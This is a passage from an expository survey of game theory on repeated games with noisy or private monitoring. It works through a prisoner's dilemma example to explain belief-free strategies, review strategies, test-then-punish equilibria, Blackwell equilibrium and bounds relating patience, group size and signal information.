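Growing blocks sustain (3, 3) here, because both players can defect after a failed test without knowing who cheated.

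Suppose the players discount, optimise exactly and base their play on the public signal. A defection gains one unit and raises the probability of a bad signal by 0.1, so to deter it, each bad signal has to reduce a player's future payoff by at least 10 units. The signal doesn't show who defected, so it has to reduce both players' payoffs. Even if both cooperate, they see a bad signal at one stage in ten, so each loses at least one unit per stage on average and gets at most 2 in a symmetric equilibrium.

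The players can do slightly better if each defects about 5% of the time. A defection is much easier to detect when the other player also defects, so a player's defection now raises the probability of a bad signal by about 0.13. The best symmetric payoff is then about 2.04, still far below 3.

### Indifference instead of a restart

With private signals, a player must also guess what her partner has seen. In 2002, Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, avoided this problem with strategies that make players indifferent. These strategies are called belief-free because a player's best choice doesn't depend on what she believes about the past.

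In the running example, suppose each player is in one of two modes. In reward mode he cooperates, and after each bad signal he switches to punishment mode with probability x. In punishment mode he defects, and after each good signal he switches back with probability x. Let D be the difference that player 2's mode makes to player 1's discounted payoff. A defection gains her 1 − δ and makes the unfavourable signal more likely by 0.8, so she is indifferent if

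$$0.8\,\delta\,x\,D=1-\delta.$$

If she cooperates while player 2 is in reward mode, false alarms reduce her payoff by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 per stage, to 2.875. If she defects while he is in punishment mode, false good signals raise it by 0.125, to 1.125. Hence D = 1.75 and x = (1 − δ)/(1.4δ), which is about 0.7% for δ = 0.99.

Every strategy of player 1 is now a best reply, including the one that makes player 2 indifferent in turn. If both players use these indifference-making strategies and start in reward mode, the strategies form an exact equilibrium with payoff (2.875, 2.875). Neither player cares whether a run of bad signals means that the other is cheating or punishing.

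The loss of 0.125 comes from the noise. With an error rate of 1% instead of 10%, it falls to about 0.01, so these strategies come close to efficiency when monitoring is almost perfect.

In 2006, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski extended this idea to general games with almost perfect monitoring and proved a folk theorem. A single action may be too crude to reward or punish a particular player, so they replaced the two actions with two strategies for a whole block, one good for the opponent and one bad for him. At the start of every block, each player is indifferent between her own two strategies and prefers no other strategy to them.

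After each block, a player chooses her next block strategy at random instead of restarting. The probabilities depend on what she saw, and they offset whatever the other player gained or lost by his behaviour. The signals are almost always right, so the players don't need to pool many of them in a statistical test.

### Reviews that a player cannot follow

When signals are noisy, players can lose less to false alarms by pooling signals. Suppose player 2 cooperates for 1,000 stages and then counts his bad signals about player 1. Player 1 fails if there are more than 120, which happens to an honest player about 1.7% of the time. Player 2 sets the odds of switching to punishment so that failing lowers her expected payoff by about 1,018 units. Very patient players are then indifferent between cooperating throughout and defecting throughout, and false alarms lower payoffs by only about 0.018 per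 stage instead of 0.125.

The limit has to be quite strict. With a limit of 120, a first defection gains player 1 only one unit but raises the probability of failure by about 0.37 percentage points, an expected loss of 3.8 units. With the earlier tolerance of 0.05, the limit would be 150. The first few defections would then carry almost no risk, and player 1 could gain about 27 units by defecting some 30 times. This gain, 0.027 per stage, is small enough for a uniform equilibrium but rules out an exact one.

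Player 1 must also be unable to track her record during the review. Otherwise, like the agent in Radner's reviews, she would stop cooperating once she was sure to pass or fail. In the running example she cannot track it, because her signals about player 2 are independent of his signals about her, so her estimate of her record depends only on her own actions.

Yamamoto (2012) generalises such strategies in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*. The players divide the game into review phases, and each player chooses one action for a whole phase. At the start of a phase, a player's strategy must be a best reply whatever happened in earlier phases and whatever actions the others have chosen for this one. The players still test at the end of each phase. As with Hörner and Olszewski, players still use their histories, but a player's own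 history no longer affects what is best for that player.

This indifference makes it easy to bound the payoffs. Suppose both actions are optimal in every phase of the prisoner's dilemma. Since cooperating all the time is a best reply and never earns more than 3 per stage, no player can get more than 3. Since a player can also defect all the time, she gets at least 1. Yamamoto proves that such bounds are tight as δ approaches 1. If the actions that are optimal also vary from phase to phase, the full folk theorem holds for the prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. In other games, this approach often doesn't reach all the feasible and individually rational payoffs.

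With more than two players, those who reward or punish someone have to coordinate. Yamamoto therefore uses some phases for communication, in which players send messages through their actions. A player who changes her action in the middle of a message may cause two others to read it differently, and she might profit from the disagreement. Further communication phases let them agree on what happened.

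### General private signals

Yamamoto's results still hold if the signals are slightly correlated. With strong correlation, a player can learn about her own record from the signals she sees. Suppose errors tend to affect both players' signals at the same stages. A player who gets 130 bad signals from a partner who should be cooperating will suspect that her own record is just as bad, and she may stop cooperating before the review ends.

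Sugaya (2022) proved in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that two patient players can overcome this problem without communicating or using a public lottery. The theorem covers all but exceptional signal structures, provided each player can receive enough different signals. Sugaya (2012), an earlier working paper, states the result for any number of players and quotes Kandori, who called the problem "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory".

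In Sugaya's construction, as Capitaine and colleagues describe it, players use long review phases and coordinate punishments by communicating through their actions. The reviews serve as the test, and this communication replaces fixed restart dates.

The problem is easier if players can talk to each other. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) shows that it is then enough that a player can statistically distinguish the others' actions. The theorem covers only payoffs that improve on an equilibrium of the stage game, because it uses such an equilibrium as the punishment.

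### Test-then-Punish: simple tests, approximate equilibrium

Capitaine and colleagues (2026) instead keep the strategy simple and relax the equilibrium requirement. Their players discount, see each other's actions and have agreed on mixed actions. Once a test indicates a deviation, everyone switches permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game, so these strategies can sustain only payoffs at least as high as that equilibrium's.

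They compare two tests. The first is valid at every stage. Before each action, the players estimate its probability from how often the player has chosen it so far. They divide this estimate by the agreed probability and multiply all the ratios so far. If the player follows the agreed probabilities, the product has an expected value of at most 1 at every stage. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches c is then at most 1/c.

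For example, suppose two players should each toss a fair coin at every stage and want the probability of ever punishing by mistake to be at most 1%. They set c = 200 for each player. If one of them always plays heads, the product after t stages is 2ᵗ/(t + 1), which first exceeds 200 at t = 12.

The second is the batch test described earlier, after which the players discard the data.

| | Test at every stage | Test after each batch |
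|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | All actions so far | Actions in the latest batch |
| **Deviations covered** | Always playing the same wrong mixed action | All |
| **False punishment** | Probability at most a chosen level over the whole game | Certain to happen eventually |
| **Equilibrium** | Approximate Nash equilibrium against the deviations covered | Approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium after most histories |

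Because the first test has a long memory, a player with a long honest record can deviate for some time before the product reaches the limit. The batch test does not allow this. She can still rearrange her actions within a batch so that the most profitable ones come first, when discounting reduces their payoffs least, but she gains little if batches are short relative to her patience.

For the batch test, Capitaine and colleagues relax subgame perfection. At every date, with probability at least 1 − δ, play must have reached a history after which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. (Here δ is not the discount factor.) After other histories, players may gain much more. This condition is weaker than the strongly uniform equilibrium of Deb and colleagues, which applies after every history.

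In the batch strategy, players discard the evidence after each batch but never end a punishment. Restarting discards the evidence and also ends the punishment. If punishment is permanent, a false alarm eventually ruins the long-run average payoff, but it may matter little to players who discount. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the formulas of Capitaine and colleagues require batches of about 1.1 million stages, which makes the probability of a false alarm in a batch at most about 3 in a billion. The first false alarm therefore takes hundreds of millions of batches on average, and these discounting players give almost no weight to payoffs beyond the first few hundred.

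### One strategy for every high discount factor

Exact equilibria with discounting often depend on the precise discount factor. In the two-mode strategy for the running example, player 2 switches to punishment after a bad signal with probability 0.7% if δ = 0.99, but 0.07% if δ = 0.999. Suppose he uses 0.7% when player 1's discount factor is 0.999. A bad signal then lowers her future payoff by more than she gains by defecting, so she strictly prefers to cooperate and will no longer carry out her own punishments.

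Cavounidis and colleagues ask what players can achieve if the same strategies must be exactly optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor. They call such strategies a Blackwell equilibrium, after a criterion that David Blackwell introduced for single decision makers in 1962. Like uniform equilibrium, it does not depend on the exact discount factor, but it rules out even small gains from deviating.

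How restrictive this is depends on the monitoring:

- **Perfect monitoring.** A folk theorem still holds, but some punishments become milder. If punishers have to randomise, the actions they use must earn them the same payoff at that very stage, since no future compensation would be right for every discount factor.
- **Imperfect public monitoring.** Without a public lottery, players can generally use only pure actions or equilibria of the stage game. In the earlier example with a single public signal, they therefore lose the small improvement from 2 to 2.04.
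- **Private monitoring with independent signals.** In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect at every stage.

The last result applies to the running example because its signals are independent. A player is therefore willing to react to them only if she is indifferent between the reactions, and no strategy can keep her indifferent at every high discount factor. Blocks and tests sustain (3, 3) as a uniform equilibrium payoff in the same game, so the difference between 3 and 1 comes entirely from the tolerance for small gains from deviating.

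Review strategies help little here. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that these strategies do not fully specify what players do within a review, so it is hard to ensure that players do the same thing for every discount factor.

### How much information does patience require?

Folk theorems usually fix the game and let δ approach 1. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) instead let patience, the number of players N and the quality of the signals vary together. Each player's action leads to an outcome that is subject to independent noise, and the signals depend only on these outcomes. The channel capacity C is the largest amount of information that the signals can carry about them. Averaged over players and time, the one-stage gain from deviating in any Nash equilibrium is then at most

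$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{C}{N}}\;\kappa\,\bar u,$$

where ū is the range of a player's payoffs and κ depends only on the noise. If defection always gains one unit, this also limits how often people cooperate on average.

For a single signal that is either good or bad, C is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the size of the group. To keep the bound at the same level in a group 100 times as large, 1/(1 − δ) must also be about 100 times as large. If each player generates a separate signal, C grows with N, and a large group does not need more patience to satisfy the bound. The bound is loose for small groups. With a single signal, 10% noise, a payoff range of 4 and δ = 0.99, the bound rules out players cooperating more than half the time only in groups of more than about 560,000.

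*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives the square root, and reviews show why it arises. A review has to take place about every 1/(1 − δ) stages for its result to matter. If that is 10,000 stages, the number of bad signals typically varies by something on the order of 100, so a single signal decides the result with a probability of around 1%. Waiting longer between reviews makes each result more reliable and each stage less likely to be decisive.

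Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a folk theorem that nearly matches the bound when each player's actions generate a separate public signal. The players still use blocks, but they replace the pass-or-fail test with a cumulative score for each player. If the signals in the running example were public, each good signal could add 0.125 to a player's score and each bad signal could subtract 1.125. The expected change is then 0 if she cooperates and −1 if she defects, which exactly offsets her gain from defecting. With a slightly larger penalty, she strictly prefers to cooperate, whatever her score and however few periods remain in the block.

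The players carry their account balances into the next block by drawing new target payoffs from a public lottery, with odds set to settle what each player is owed. Over 10,000 stages of cooperation, an account typically moves by only about 37.5 units, so changing the next block's target by less than 0.02 per stage is almost always enough.

Occasionally an account grows too large to settle. Its owner then has no reason to cooperate for the rest of the block, and everyone has to change their behaviour. Since a player's account depends only on signals about herself, no player can make another's account grow too large. But the more players there are, the more likely it is that at least one account will. This is why the theorem requires slightly more patience or information than the bound, by a factor of log N.

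Collective punishments work much less well in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if all players' future payoffs rise and fall together, 1/(1 − δ) has to grow almost exponentially with N to sustain cooperation. One player's action then rarely decides whether the group is punished, but bad luck easily can. They contrast this with the maple syrup cartel in Quebec, which has more than 7,000 producers. The cartel monitors each producer's sales and fines those who break its rules, and fear of a price war does not seem to be why producers comply.
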